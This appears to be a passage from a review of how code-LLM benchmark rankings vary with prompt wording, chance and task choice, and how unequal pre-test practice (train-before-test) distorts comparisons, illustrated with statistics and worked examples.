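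Pan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation*, studied rankings more systematically. They wrote 100 versions of the prompt template for each of eight tasks, changing details such as headings, capital letters and phrasing but not the meaning. They then tested ten open-weight models, all now superseded, on every version. The tasks were predicting a program's inputs or outputs, writing tests and spotting defects. None involved writing a program from a description, so the results may not apply exactly to code generation.

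To measure how well the 100 rankings agreed, they used Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of prompts and n is the number of models. A model's total is the sum of its ranks across all the prompts, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. W is 1 if the models rank in the same order on every prompt and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

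On seven of the eight tasks, W was between 0.83 and 0.94, so rewording the prompt left the ranking largely unchanged. A major reason is probably that the ten models differed widely in performance. Among the five Llama models alone, W was as low as 0.59 on one of the test-writing tasks.

The exception was defect detection, where W for all ten models was 0.30. This task has a yes-or-no answer, and in the examples that Pan and colleagues print, the models' accuracy ranges from 42% to 58%. Guessing would give about the same accuracy, and it wouldn't produce a stable ranking of the models.

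A small change in wording can still reverse the ranking of two models. In another test-writing task, Pan and colleagues changed "Your test method should begin with:" to "Initiate your test method with:". CodeLlama-13B's pass rate fell from 78% to 46%, while Mistral-7B's rose from 50% to 55%.

A prompt that works well for one model is also a poor guide to what works for another. Pan and colleagues listed each model's ten best templates out of the 100 and compared the lists for pairs of models. On average, 5% to 12% of the templates on either list were on both, depending on the task. Choosing templates at random would give about 5%.

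Pan and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's accuracy and its sensitivity to wording. *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (2025), which tested 14 models with prompts rewritten to express different emotions and personalities, likewise reports that accuracy and stability were largely unrelated.

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that, on benchmarks outside programming, rigid rules for reading answers often mark correct answers wrong, and that rankings are steadier with more flexible grading. Tests avoid part of this problem because they run the code, but a script must first extract the code from the response. Pan and colleagues limited answers in defect detection to 30 tokens, so a template that led a model to explain itself before answering could have lowered that model's score.

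Faulty paraphrases can change a ranking too. *FormInv* describes an audit that found four paraphrases with the wrong meaning among 129 groups of problems in a mathematics benchmark. Removing those four dropped GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

### Prompting techniques and framing

People who write prompts often add standard techniques in the hope of getting better code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, tested five of them:

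- two examples of inputs with the correct outputs, known as few-shot prompting
- an instruction to think step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting
- a persona, such as a developer who follows best practices
- the function's signature, meaning its name and the inputs it takes
- a list of available software packages

The CodePromptEval dataset contains 7,072 prompts, made by applying all 32 combinations of the prompting techniques to 221 Python functions from real projects. The models tested were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral, so these results also describe older models. Only adding the function's signature or examples significantly improved correctness, and combining techniques didn't reliably help further. Both additions give the model information about the function it has to write, while a persona or an instruction to think carefully does not.

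*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with six older models, including GPT-4o. On the same 195 tasks, adding examples raised GPT-4o's score by 3.9 points in the original data but only 1.3 in the repeat. GPT-4o also scored 5 to 8 points lower in the repeat with each of the three prompts that the studies shared, a larger difference than adding examples made in either study. The cause is unclear, though the repeat's limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have contributed.

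The ranking of two models also changed in the repeat. With a plain prompt, Qwen2 7B solved an average of 72 tasks and Mistral-7B solved 68. With examples added, Qwen2 fell to 68 and Mistral rose to 75. The order with each prompt was the same in all three runs, but the runs used the same 195 tasks, and gaps this small might not appear with a different set.

General statements about priorities seem to matter less. Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, gave three models 50 contest problems with four framings. One asked only for an effective solution, and the others told the model to prioritise passing all the tests, running efficiently, or both. The table shows the average percentage of correctness tests passed.

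| Model | Neutral | Correctness | Efficiency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 96.0 | 95.6 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.6 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 92.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 70.9 | 72.6 |

The three models ranked in the same order under every framing. Claude Opus 4's score varied the most, by 2.3 points, but it was always at least 20 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Framing did have some influence on what Claude Opus 4 optimised, since its score on separate efficiency tests rose from 33.8 with the neutral prompt to 37.2 with the efficiency prompt. These are 2025 models, but the correctness results fit what Zhou and colleagues found with shorter instructions in 2026.

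### Fixed, averaged and best prompts

Identical wording doesn't give every model an equal chance to do well, although it removes one difference between their tests. Benchmark designers may adjust a prompt until it works on the models available to them, and a model from another family may have learned from prompts with a different layout. In Pan and colleagues' study, the best templates for different models barely overlapped, so any single template is likely to suit some models better than others. A fair comparison should give every model the same information about the task, but the wording can sometimes differ.

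There are three common ways to handle this. A researcher can use one fixed prompt, average each model's scores over many prompts, or find the best prompt for each model. Suppose two models attempt a very large set of tasks with four prompts that mean the same thing:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 70% |
| 2 | 50% | 72% |
| 3 | 84% | 69% |
| 4 | 48% | 69% |
| Average | 64% | 70% |
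| Best | 84% | 72% |

Model A beats model B by 4 points with prompt 1, but B wins by 6 points when scores are averaged across prompts. When each model uses its best prompt, A wins by 12 points. All three results are correct because each comparison measures something different.

A **fixed prompt** shows which model does better with that exact text. A company needs to know this if its product has a built-in prompt and it wants to change the model without rewriting the prompt. A single fixed prompt is a poor basis for a general ranking, since model B would have won by 22 points with prompt 2. The vericoding benchmark used the same prompt for every model within each language.

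An **average over many prompts** shows which model is likely to do better for people who write their own prompts. B is the safer choice for them because its score hardly depends on the wording. However, the average is only reliable if the tested prompts resemble what real users type, and paraphrases written by a language model may not. *TREAT* (2025) recommends using several prompts, especially for test writing, code review and finding vulnerabilities, where wording made the most difference.

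Testing each model with its **best prompt** comes closest to measuring capability, and it suits a team that will choose one model and then tune its prompt. It is also the easiest design to get wrong. Suppose a model solves 70% of tasks regardless of wording, and a researcher tries 20 prompts, each on a new set of 100 tasks. The highest of the 20 scores will average nearly 79% by luck alone. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that random seeds and small test sets can change which prompt ranks first. Researchers should therefore choose each model's prompt using one set of tasks, measure its score on another, and try the same number of prompts for every model.

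Choosing the best result for each problem separately is even more generous. *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment* (2025) compares models by their best results across variants of a prompt, and finds that an older model, CodeGen, then overtakes CodeLlama. But each variant gives the model another attempt, so part of the improvement is the same as the gain from pass@1 to pass@k. Comparing these results with those from the same number of attempts at the original prompt would show how much the rewording itself adds.

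## Dividing the variation among model, prompt, task and chance

A table of scores can show that both the model and the prompt affect accuracy, but not how much of the variation comes from each, from the tasks, or from chance. Researchers estimate these shares by fitting an equation to the results, but they can separate only the influences that the experiment varied.

### Adding effects on the log-odds scale

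Percentages are awkward to add because they can't go below 0 or above 100, so statisticians convert them to log-odds. If a model solves a task with probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises 50% to 73% but 90% only to 96%, and no sum of effects can push a probability past 100%.

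The log-odds of a correct answer are then a sum:

log-odds = baseline + model + prompt + task + (model × prompt) + (model × task) + (prompt × task) + (model × prompt × task)

The model term is high for a strong model, the prompt term for a helpful prompt and the task term for an easy task. The terms in brackets are interactions. The model × task term, for example, is positive if a model does better on a task than expected from its general ability and the task's difficulty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation of this kind for AI agents, with harnesses in place of prompts.

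The equation gives only a probability, so each actual answer depends on chance. A single failure could be bad luck, or the model could be unable to do that task with that prompt. Hardy and colleagues point out that with only one run per combination, nobody can tell the last interaction in the equation from chance. Repeated runs separate the two, because the model, prompt and task stay the same and any difference between the runs is chance.

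### Why one prompt can't show an interaction

Suppose two models attempt the same task many times with each of two prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 80% |
| Model B | 75% | 60% |

If model A with prompt 1 is the baseline, with log-odds of 0, switching to model B adds 1.10 and switching to prompt 2 adds 1.39. Without an interaction, model B with prompt 2 would have log-odds of 1.10 + 1.39 = 2.49, or a success rate of about 92%. Adding percentages instead would predict 75 + 30 = 105%. The actual rate is 60%, or 0.41 in log-odds, so the interaction is about −2.1, larger in size than either of the other two effects.

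A researcher who used only prompt 1 would find model B 25 points ahead, while one who used only prompt 2 would find it 20 points behind. Each gap combines the general difference between the models with the interaction for that prompt, and neither researcher could separate the two from a single column of the table. Running prompt 1 more times would only make the 25-point estimate more precise.

Hardy and colleagues express the same limit as a formula for how reliably a benchmark ranks models:

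reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × harness)/h + V(rest)/(t × h)]

V is the variance of each term, t is the number of tasks and h is the number of harnesses. Reliability runs from 0 to 1. As t grows, the second and fourth terms in the square brackets shrink towards zero, but the harness term stays the same. Hardy and colleagues applied this formula to nine benchmarks for agents, several of them for programming, each with only two or three harnesses. They estimate that even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. The algebra is the same for prompts, so adding tasks to a benchmark can't make up for having only one prompt.

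In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) found a large interaction between model and prompt on HumanEval's problems with stricter tests. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1 solved 89.6% and o3-mini only 59.8%. This 30-point gap nearly disappeared when the prompt asked for the code inside JSON or XML, two formats for structured data, and both models averaged between 88% and 89%. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the change to o3-mini's hidden reasoning. But they used different methods to extract the code from plain, JSON and XML answers, so some of o3-mini's plain answers may have been correct programs that the script extracted incorrectly.

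### A deviance analysis of 13 exercises and five models

Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, report an unusually large number of repeated runs. They gave five OpenAI models (two from the GPT-4 series and three from the GPT-5 series) 13 Python exercises, some about security and some from the puzzle series Advent of Code. They planned 60 runs of each exercise on each model, or 3,900 in all, and about 67% produced the correct output.

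To compare the influence of the exercise and the model, they fitted an equation for the log-odds of a correct answer and measured how much worse it fitted when they removed each one. The measure of poor fit is called deviance. For groups of n runs with y successes, where the equation predicts ŷ successes, it is

deviance = 2 × Σ [y ln(y/ŷ) + (n − y) ln((n − y)/(n − ŷ))]

A perfect fit has a deviance of zero. Suppose one model solves an exercise in 50 of 60 runs and another in 40 of 60. An equation with a separate term for each model fits exactly. Without those terms, it predicts 45 successes for both, and the deviance rises to 4.5.

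Some rise in deviance is normal even when the models are equally good, because chance makes their results differ. The expected rise from chance is about 1 for each degree of freedom, which here means each number removed from the equation. Comparing two models takes one number, comparing five models takes four, and comparing 13 exercises takes 12. With one number removed, chance alone would raise the deviance by more than 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a rise of 4.5 is statistically significant, though not by much.

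| Removed from the equation | Rise in deviance | Degrees of freedom | Rise per degree of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prompt ID" | 1,693.59 | 12 | 141 |
| Model | 397.81 | 4 | 99 |

Both rises are far too large to be chance. In this study, "prompt ID" means the exercise, and each exercise had only one wording, which served as its prompt. The first rise therefore shows that some exercises were much harder than others, not that the prompt matters four times as much as the model. It doesn't measure the effect of rewording a request.

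Comparing 1,694 for the exercise with 398 for the model also exaggerates the difference between them. The exercise has three times as many degrees of freedom, which give it more ways to improve the fit. Per degree of freedom, its figure is about 1.4 times the model's, instead of 4.3 times. Neither 1,694 nor 398 measures the size of an effect in percentage points, since ten times as many runs with the same success rates would make both numbers about ten times larger.

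Some of the apparent difficulty of these exercises may come from their wording. One of the most common failures was a program that printed nothing, often because it looked for an outside file such as `password.txt` when the data was already in the prompt. One more sentence of instructions might have prevented some of these failures. Testing this would require at least two wordings of each exercise.

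The published analysis also has no term for the interaction between model and exercise, although 60 runs per pairing were enough to include one. Egli and Balebako report that some models never solved certain exercises while others solved them consistently. If much of that difference is due to interaction, an equation without the term counts real differences as chance and overstates the certainty of its results. With rises this large, the conclusion that both factors matter would probably hold, but the exact ratio of their effects is less certain.

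### Twelve models, ten wordings and one creative task

Varying the model and prompt while keeping the task the same separates their effects more cleanly. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models for unusual uses for a plastic bottle. Each model responded 100 times to each of ten versions of the request, giving 12,000 responses in total. An automatic scorer rated the ideas for originality from 1 to 5, and the study measured fluency by counting the ideas in each response.

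These outcomes are scores and counts, so the equation adds effects directly without log-odds:

score = average + model + prompt + (model × prompt) + chance

The variance of each term, divided by the total, is its share of the variation.

| Source of variation | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model × prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Chance | 10.56% | 33.70% |

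The same prompts accounted for more than a third of the variation in originality but almost none in list length, probably because several pushed for originality and none asked for a longer list. One, for example, told the model it was the most creative person on the planet. The rankings also show an interaction between model and prompt. Gemini 3 Pro came first or second for originality with every prompt, while Grok 4.1 came first with the creative persona and as low as eleventh with others.

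The percentages don't carry over to code. Haase and colleagues warn that the shares may differ for programming or mathematics. A persona can change how original a model's ideas are, but a request for a working program usually already makes correctness the goal. Chance also affects the originality score less than it affects a single program's pass-or-fail result, because each score averages about 48 ideas and random differences partly cancel out. Because the study used only one task, it can't estimate how much variation comes from task difficulty, which is often the largest share in code.

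### When the same model passes and fails the same task

Two models with the same pass rate can differ greatly in how consistently they solve each task. Suppose one model solves the same 60 of 100 tasks every time, and another has a 60% chance of solving each task. Both pass on 60% of attempts, but if each task is run five times, the first model solves 60 tasks all five times, while the second solves only about eight tasks all five times (0.6⁵ = 0.078).

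Wang describes this difference with a standard identity, in which the total variance of a pass/fail result is the variance between tasks plus the average variance within a task. With an overall pass rate of 60%, the total is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. All of this variance is between tasks for the first model and within tasks, due to chance, for the second.

The five runs of 100 LeetCode problems by Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, show where real models fall between these extremes. Their published averages imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed some runs and failed others on 30 to 44 of the problems, while Qwen-Turbo did so on only four or five. After a correction for having only five runs, chance accounts for about 35% of the variance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 5% for Qwen-Turbo.

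Across the 16 models and both prompts, the share of attempts that passed was 2.4 to 17.8 percentage points higher than the share of problems solved on all five runs. The gap was largest for models with mid-range accuracy. The variance within a task is p(1−p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. This is highest when p is 0.5, and very strong or very weak models have fewer tasks near that value. Models that reason before answering were no more consistent than others with similar accuracy, though only four of the models tested did so.

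Scoring models on consistency can also change their ranking. With the longer prompt, GPT-4.1 passed on 59.6% of attempts and GPT-4.1-mini on 58.4%, but GPT-4.1-mini solved more problems on all five runs (50.0% against 47.5%). Both gaps could be due to chance. Switching prompts made no statistically significant difference to any model's five-run score. However, a test on 100 problems would detect a real 4-point change less than a fifth of the time, so this is weak evidence that the prompt made no difference.

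If a study runs each prompt only once, variation due to chance is counted in the prompt's share. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in eight benchmarks, including HumanEval, with changes such as typing errors, extra symbols and paraphrases. They found that prompt wording could account for up to half of the variation in a single model's results. But they ran each version once, so they describe the prompt's share as an upper limit. Most of the benchmarks were also multiple-choice, where a different answer letter is enough to change the result.

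*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied agents that fix reported bugs, using the repeated runs which are needed to separate chance from other sources of variation. For two older Llama models, each run at least four times on 522 bug reports, the difficulty of the report accounted for 53% of the variation and chance for 42%. The interaction between model and report accounted for 4.6%, which leaves almost nothing for the average difference between the two models. The prompt did not vary, so its share is unknown.

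### Why the shares depend on what a study includes

The share of variance due to each factor depends on which models, prompts and tasks are tested. Suppose two models always score 5 points above and 5 points below the average for a task. On three tasks with average scores of 20%, 50% and 80%, the variance between tasks is 600 and the variance between models is 25, so the model accounts for 4% of the total. If the tasks instead average 45%, 50% and 55%, the variance between tasks falls to about 17 and the model accounts for 60%, although the gap between the models is still 10 points on every task.

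Adding models has a similar effect. In a larger dataset of bug fixes, Shi and Assunção found that differences in model ability explained 2.5% of the variance among seven recent models and about 10% among 23 more varied ones tested on the same 500 bug reports.

*DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with the same prompt templates on 18 specialised languages, including Dafny, Lean and the hardware language Verilog. The language accounted for 77.0% of the variation in correctness and the model for 7.9%, with 15.2% left for interaction and everything else. Those figures count every language equally, and the model's share rises to 11.8% when languages with more tasks count for more. The seven models were mostly small and included none of the leading closed models, so a wider range could have raised the model's share. All seven scored zero on three of the languages, and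 an easier set of languages could have lowered the language's share.

The prompt share also depends on which prompts are tested. In Haase and colleagues' study, the versions with only a paraphrase, typing errors or a different order scored about the same for originality as the basic request. Ten prompts of that kind would have produced a prompt share much smaller than 36%.

The choice of scale can also change each source's share of the variation. On the log-odds scale used in Hardy and colleagues' equation, chance has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.3. On the pass/fail scale, its variance is the average of p(1−p), where p is the probability of passing, and this falls towards zero when nearly every task is either very easy or impossible. Two analyses of the same results can therefore report different percentages and both be correct.

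Differences between models can explain a small share of the variation and still matter to someone choosing a model. Shi and Assunção found a share of 2.5% for seven models. Because single pass/fail results vary so much, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between the models' scores. The best model fixed 76.8% of the bugs, while the average was 71.5%. Task difficulty explained far more of the variation, but a team with a bug to fix can usually choose which model to use.

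## Giving every model the same preparation before the test

A statistical analysis can show that one model beats another on a benchmark, but not whether the winner is more capable in general or has had more practice with similar questions. Giving every model the same practice and then testing them again can help separate these explanations. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) did this with 53 models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Their benchmarks covered knowledge and mathematics, not programming, but the reasoning applies to any skill.

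Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" for any practice that brings a model's training closer to the tasks in a test. Developers do this openly. The makers of Qwen 1.5 and Olmo 1.7, for instance, mixed example instructions and answers into pretraining, and Google chose Gemma's mix of pretraining text partly based on benchmark results. The researchers consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it means two models can have had very different amounts of preparation for the same test.

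### Newer and older models with equal computing power

All 53 were base models, meaning that they had gone through pretraining but not post-training. They ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters (another word for weights). Larger models and those with more training text usually do better, so a fair comparison of newer and older models has to allow for the computing power that went into each. The study estimated it as

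C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where C is the number of arithmetic operations. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fitted an equation to the models' scores on two benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. The equation is

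accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + chance

Here r is the accuracy from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU because each question has four options. Models with log C below c can only guess, and above that point accuracy rises by α for each one-unit increase in log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average difference in accuracy between newer and older models with the same computing power.

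Suppose models start to do better than guessing on MMLU at 10²² training operations, and every tenfold increase after that adds 15 points. An older model trained with 10²³ operations should then score 40%. If θ is 7 points, a newer model trained with the same number of operations should score 47%.

The value of θ was 6.8 points on MMLU and 16.8 points on GSM8K, both statistically significant. Developers appeared to have learned how to get much higher scores from the same computing power.

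Next, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all 53 models, which means training them further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. The larger set held about 200 million tokens, less than a thousandth of any model's pretraining text. Many older models improved a lot, some of them from the level of guessing, while the newer ones improved little. The gap between the groups shrank to 0.5 points on MMLU and 0.1 on GSM8K, and neither remaining gap was statistically significant.

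After equal practice, the 53 models' scores still varied widely, and computing power predicted them better than before. The share of the variation that the equation explained rose from 94% to 99% on MMLU and from 91% to 96% on GSM8K. Large models trained on a lot of text still had an advantage, but being newer no longer gave a model one.

### Creating a gap and removing it

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides practice, so this comparison alone can't prove that practice caused the gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to create a similar gap using only the older models. They split these at random into two groups and fine-tuned one group on the practice questions. After adjusting for computing power, that group led the other by 9.2 points on MMLU and 19.4 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When they fine-tuned both groups, the gaps fell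 to 0.5 and 1.6 points.

Because the split was random, practice was the only systematic difference between the groups. The experiment shows that practice can produce a gap of the observed size, and that more practice for everyone can remove it. The newer models' lead also disappeared after equal practice, as we would expect if unequal practice had caused it, though this doesn't prove that it did.

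The practice could have shown older models how to use knowledge they already had, or it could have taught them something new. On MMLU, the first explanation is more likely. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that MMLU's training questions mostly test reading comprehension, while the test itself covers general knowledge. Practice in reading comprehension can teach a model how to answer multiple-choice questions, but not much law or chemistry. On GSM8K, 600,000 worked problems could well have taught the older models some mathematics. In that case, the newer models' lead was a real difference in skill, though a modest amount of training could erase it.

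### Practice or leaked answers

Practising a kind of task, as a student does with old exams, is different from seeing the test itself beforehand. Researchers call seeing the test early contamination, and they agree that it makes a score invalid. Some models could reproduce original fixes from SWE-bench Verified, probably because they had already seen the test.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested which of these mattered more using two other multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a short text). They asked the same questions in two formats. In the cloze format, the prompt omits the options. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each possible answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. In the MMLU format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the model has to give the right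 letter.

In the cloze format, newer and older models with the same computing power differed by 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. With lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. The more natural explanation is that they had practised answering with letters, since memorising the answers should have given them a lead in both formats. A leaked copy with lettered options might help only in that format, so the experiment doesn't rule out contamination completely. Fine-tuning all the models nearly removed the gap here too.

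| Groups compared | Benchmark | Gap before equal practice (points) | Gap after equal practice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 16.8 | 0.1 |
| Older models with and without practice | MMLU | 9.2 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | GSM8K | 19.4 | 1.6 |
| Newer and older models, lettered options | ARC | 12.0 | 1.4 |
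| Newer and older models, lettered options | HellaSwag | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Keeping test questions secret doesn't by itself make a comparison fair. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on newer benchmarks whose designers took special care to avoid contamination, and found signs of unequal practice in every one.

Practice also affects how to read very low scores. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models seem to lack it and it appears only above a certain size, marked by c in the equation. As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the models more, smaller ones began to do better than guessing, until the sudden jump largely disappeared. A score of zero on an unfamiliar kind of task, which some models got in Lean, may therefore understate how close a model is to solving it.

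### How far benchmarks agree on a ranking

If unequal practice distorts rankings, it should distort them differently on each benchmark, because a developer may have prepared a model well for one test and badly for another. Equal practice should then make the rankings agree more across benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this prediction on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in total, using questions from that benchmark's training set. This method, which they call train-before-test, measures model potential.

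To compare the rankings from two benchmarks, they used Kendall's τ, a relative of the W that Pan and colleagues used for many rankings at once. It looks at every pair of models and asks whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four models form six pairs. If two benchmarks order five pairs the same way and one pair differently, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. τ is 1 when the two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

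When Zhang and colleagues tested the models as released, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52. After equal practice it was 0.76. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, so, ignoring ties, two typical benchmarks ranked about 440 pairs in opposite orders before the practice and about 220 after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest changes were on benchmarks that had looked like outliers. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options, had an average τ of 0.23 with the other benchmarks before fine-tuning and 0.74 afterwards.

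Even the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a τ of only 0.55 with the models as released, so someone looking for the best model for mathematics could have got quite different answers depending on which one they used. After the models had equal practice, τ was 0.84.

Some of this improvement may come from models that didn't understand a task's format before practice. Such models score close to guessing, so their ranking is mostly luck. Practice raises their scores above chance and reveals real differences between them. This fits the idea that unequal practice had hidden those differences, but it also means that agreement might rise less among strong models that already understand every format.

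### One number per model

Zhang and colleagues also asked how many separate abilities they needed to explain the table of scores, which has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In the simplest case, a single number per model is enough:

score = benchmark's average + benchmark's sensitivity × model's number

Suppose benchmark X has an average of 50% and a sensitivity of 10, and benchmark Y has an average of 70% and a sensitivity of 4. A model with the number 1.5 would score 65% on X and 76% on Y, and a model with the number −1 would score 40% on X and 66% on Y. If every score followed this rule exactly, all the benchmarks would rank the models in the same order, and this one factor would explain all the variance. If some models were good at mathematics and others at medicine, describing the table would require a second number for each model, and perhaps a third.

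After equal practice, one factor explained 86% of the variance across all 61 models, and 93% within a single model family. Earlier studies of models as released also found one dominant factor, which rose with training compute, but the other factors were too large to ignore. Zhang and colleagues suggest these other factors may largely reflect how much each model had practised each kind of task.

Zhang and colleagues use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, to address the concern that fine-tuning itself made the models alike. Among base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted benchmark performance afterward, so the models' ranking after fine-tuning reflects differences that already existed.

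The 86% still depends on the choice of models and benchmarks, as any share of variance does. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and a range that wide makes general ability look dominant. Among models of similar size, one factor would probably explain less. The choice of benchmarks may also have raised the figure. Zhang and colleagues left out six because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Leaving them out is sensible if the aim is to give every model effective practice, but it removes cases in which practice worked unevenly.

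### Practice without a training set

To give every model the same practice, researchers have to choose the examples. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several public collections, and its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by over 16 points depending on the collection. A ranking after equal practice could therefore depend on which examples the researchers chose. Many benchmarks also have no training set to draw examples from.

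Wang and Heckel's alternative uses reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a model for good answers, and it needs only one example with a known answer. It has two stages:

1. The model attempts the one example many times and receives a reward for correct answers, which teaches it what kind of answer the task needs.
2. The model answers each benchmark question 32 times. A script treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it, so the model never sees the real answers.

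The choice of example changed the MATH500 result by less than 1 point. The method also made rankings more consistent, raising the correlation between GSM8K and MathQA from 0.58 to 0.91. To check whether training on the test questions without the answers invalidates the test, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

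The main finding concerns models that other researchers had improved with extra mathematics training. In the published results, these versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math beat the original by an average of 27 points. After the two-stage practice, the original nearly matched them. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model changed even more. On MATH500 it had scored 0.6% against 50.0% for a version with extra training, and after practice it scored 40.5% against 46.3%.

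These comparisons are less controlled than those of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues because the scores before practice come from the papers that introduced each model, while Wang and Heckel measured the scores after practice themselves, with their own prompt and a limit of 3,072 tokens per answer. The improved Llama version scored lower after practice than in its own paper, so part of the narrowing may come from the different set-up. However, models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, still scored higher than the original after all the models had practised, so some kinds of training do more than make a model familiar with the test.

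Wang and Heckel tested their method on mathematics and medical diagnosis, but not on code, and they say that it doesn't suit code generation. A script can count how many of 32 attempts at a mathematics problem end in the same number, but two correct programs can look completely different. Comparing the programs' outputs would be unreliable too, because several programs with the same bug would also agree. The medical experiment shows the risk of training on an unreliable vote. When Wang and Heckel left out the first stage, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases, because a model that always gives the same answer always wins the vote.

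### Code, large models and closed models

Neither of the two main studies used a code-generation benchmark. Most of Zhang and colleagues' 24 benchmarks are multiple-choice, and only GSM8K and NQ-Open require a model to write out its answer. Writing a program is very different from choosing a letter, because one wrong line can fail every test, so a single factor may not explain 86% of the variance in code accuracy as well. These studies give good reason to suspect unequal practice when two models differ on code, but they don't show how much of the difference it causes.

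Model size also limits this approach. Zhang and colleagues had the computing power to fine-tune models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues went up to 70 billion. Even for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, Wang and Heckel needed about 10 hours of fine-tuning before a GSM8K test that took 19 minutes.

Train-before-test requires fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private. Even where a company sells fine-tuning as a service, outsiders can't check that two companies train their models in the same way, or know how much practice each model has already had. So nobody outside these companies can use train-before-test to find out whether GPT-5 beat GPT-5-mini in Lean because of practice or general ability.

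### The model as released

Most people never fine-tune a model. They use it as its developer released it, so good preparation is part of what makes it useful to them. If one company trained its model on a lot of Rust and another didn't, a Rust programmer has good reason to prefer the first model, even if the second could have been just as good with the same training.

Zhang and colleagues accept this point. They say that testing models as released is still the way to measure ready-to-use performance, while train-before-test measures how good a model can become after someone adapts it. The difference matters to a company that plans to train an open-weight model on its own code, because the best model as released may not be the best one after that training.

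These results also suggest a limit to the objection. A model's preparation helps users only if it carries over to their own work. A Rust programmer would benefit from a model's practice in writing Rust, but only people who ask multiple-choice questions would benefit from its practice in answering with the letters A to D. A released model's score reflects both kinds of preparation. Before fine-tuning, rankings from different benchmarks agreed poorly, so a ranking from one benchmark may also be a poor guide to how models perform on a user's own tasks.

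Some researchers instead conclude from that disagreement that models really have different strengths, and that users should pick the benchmark closest to their needs. Zhang and colleagues reply that this is hard when two benchmarks for the same subject disagree. They add that developers can't afford to train a separate model for every use and need some way to tell whether a general-purpose model is improving. Their reply is strong for the small models in their study, but it is still unclear how much of the disagreement would disappear for larger models with equal practice.

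### High index scores and real work

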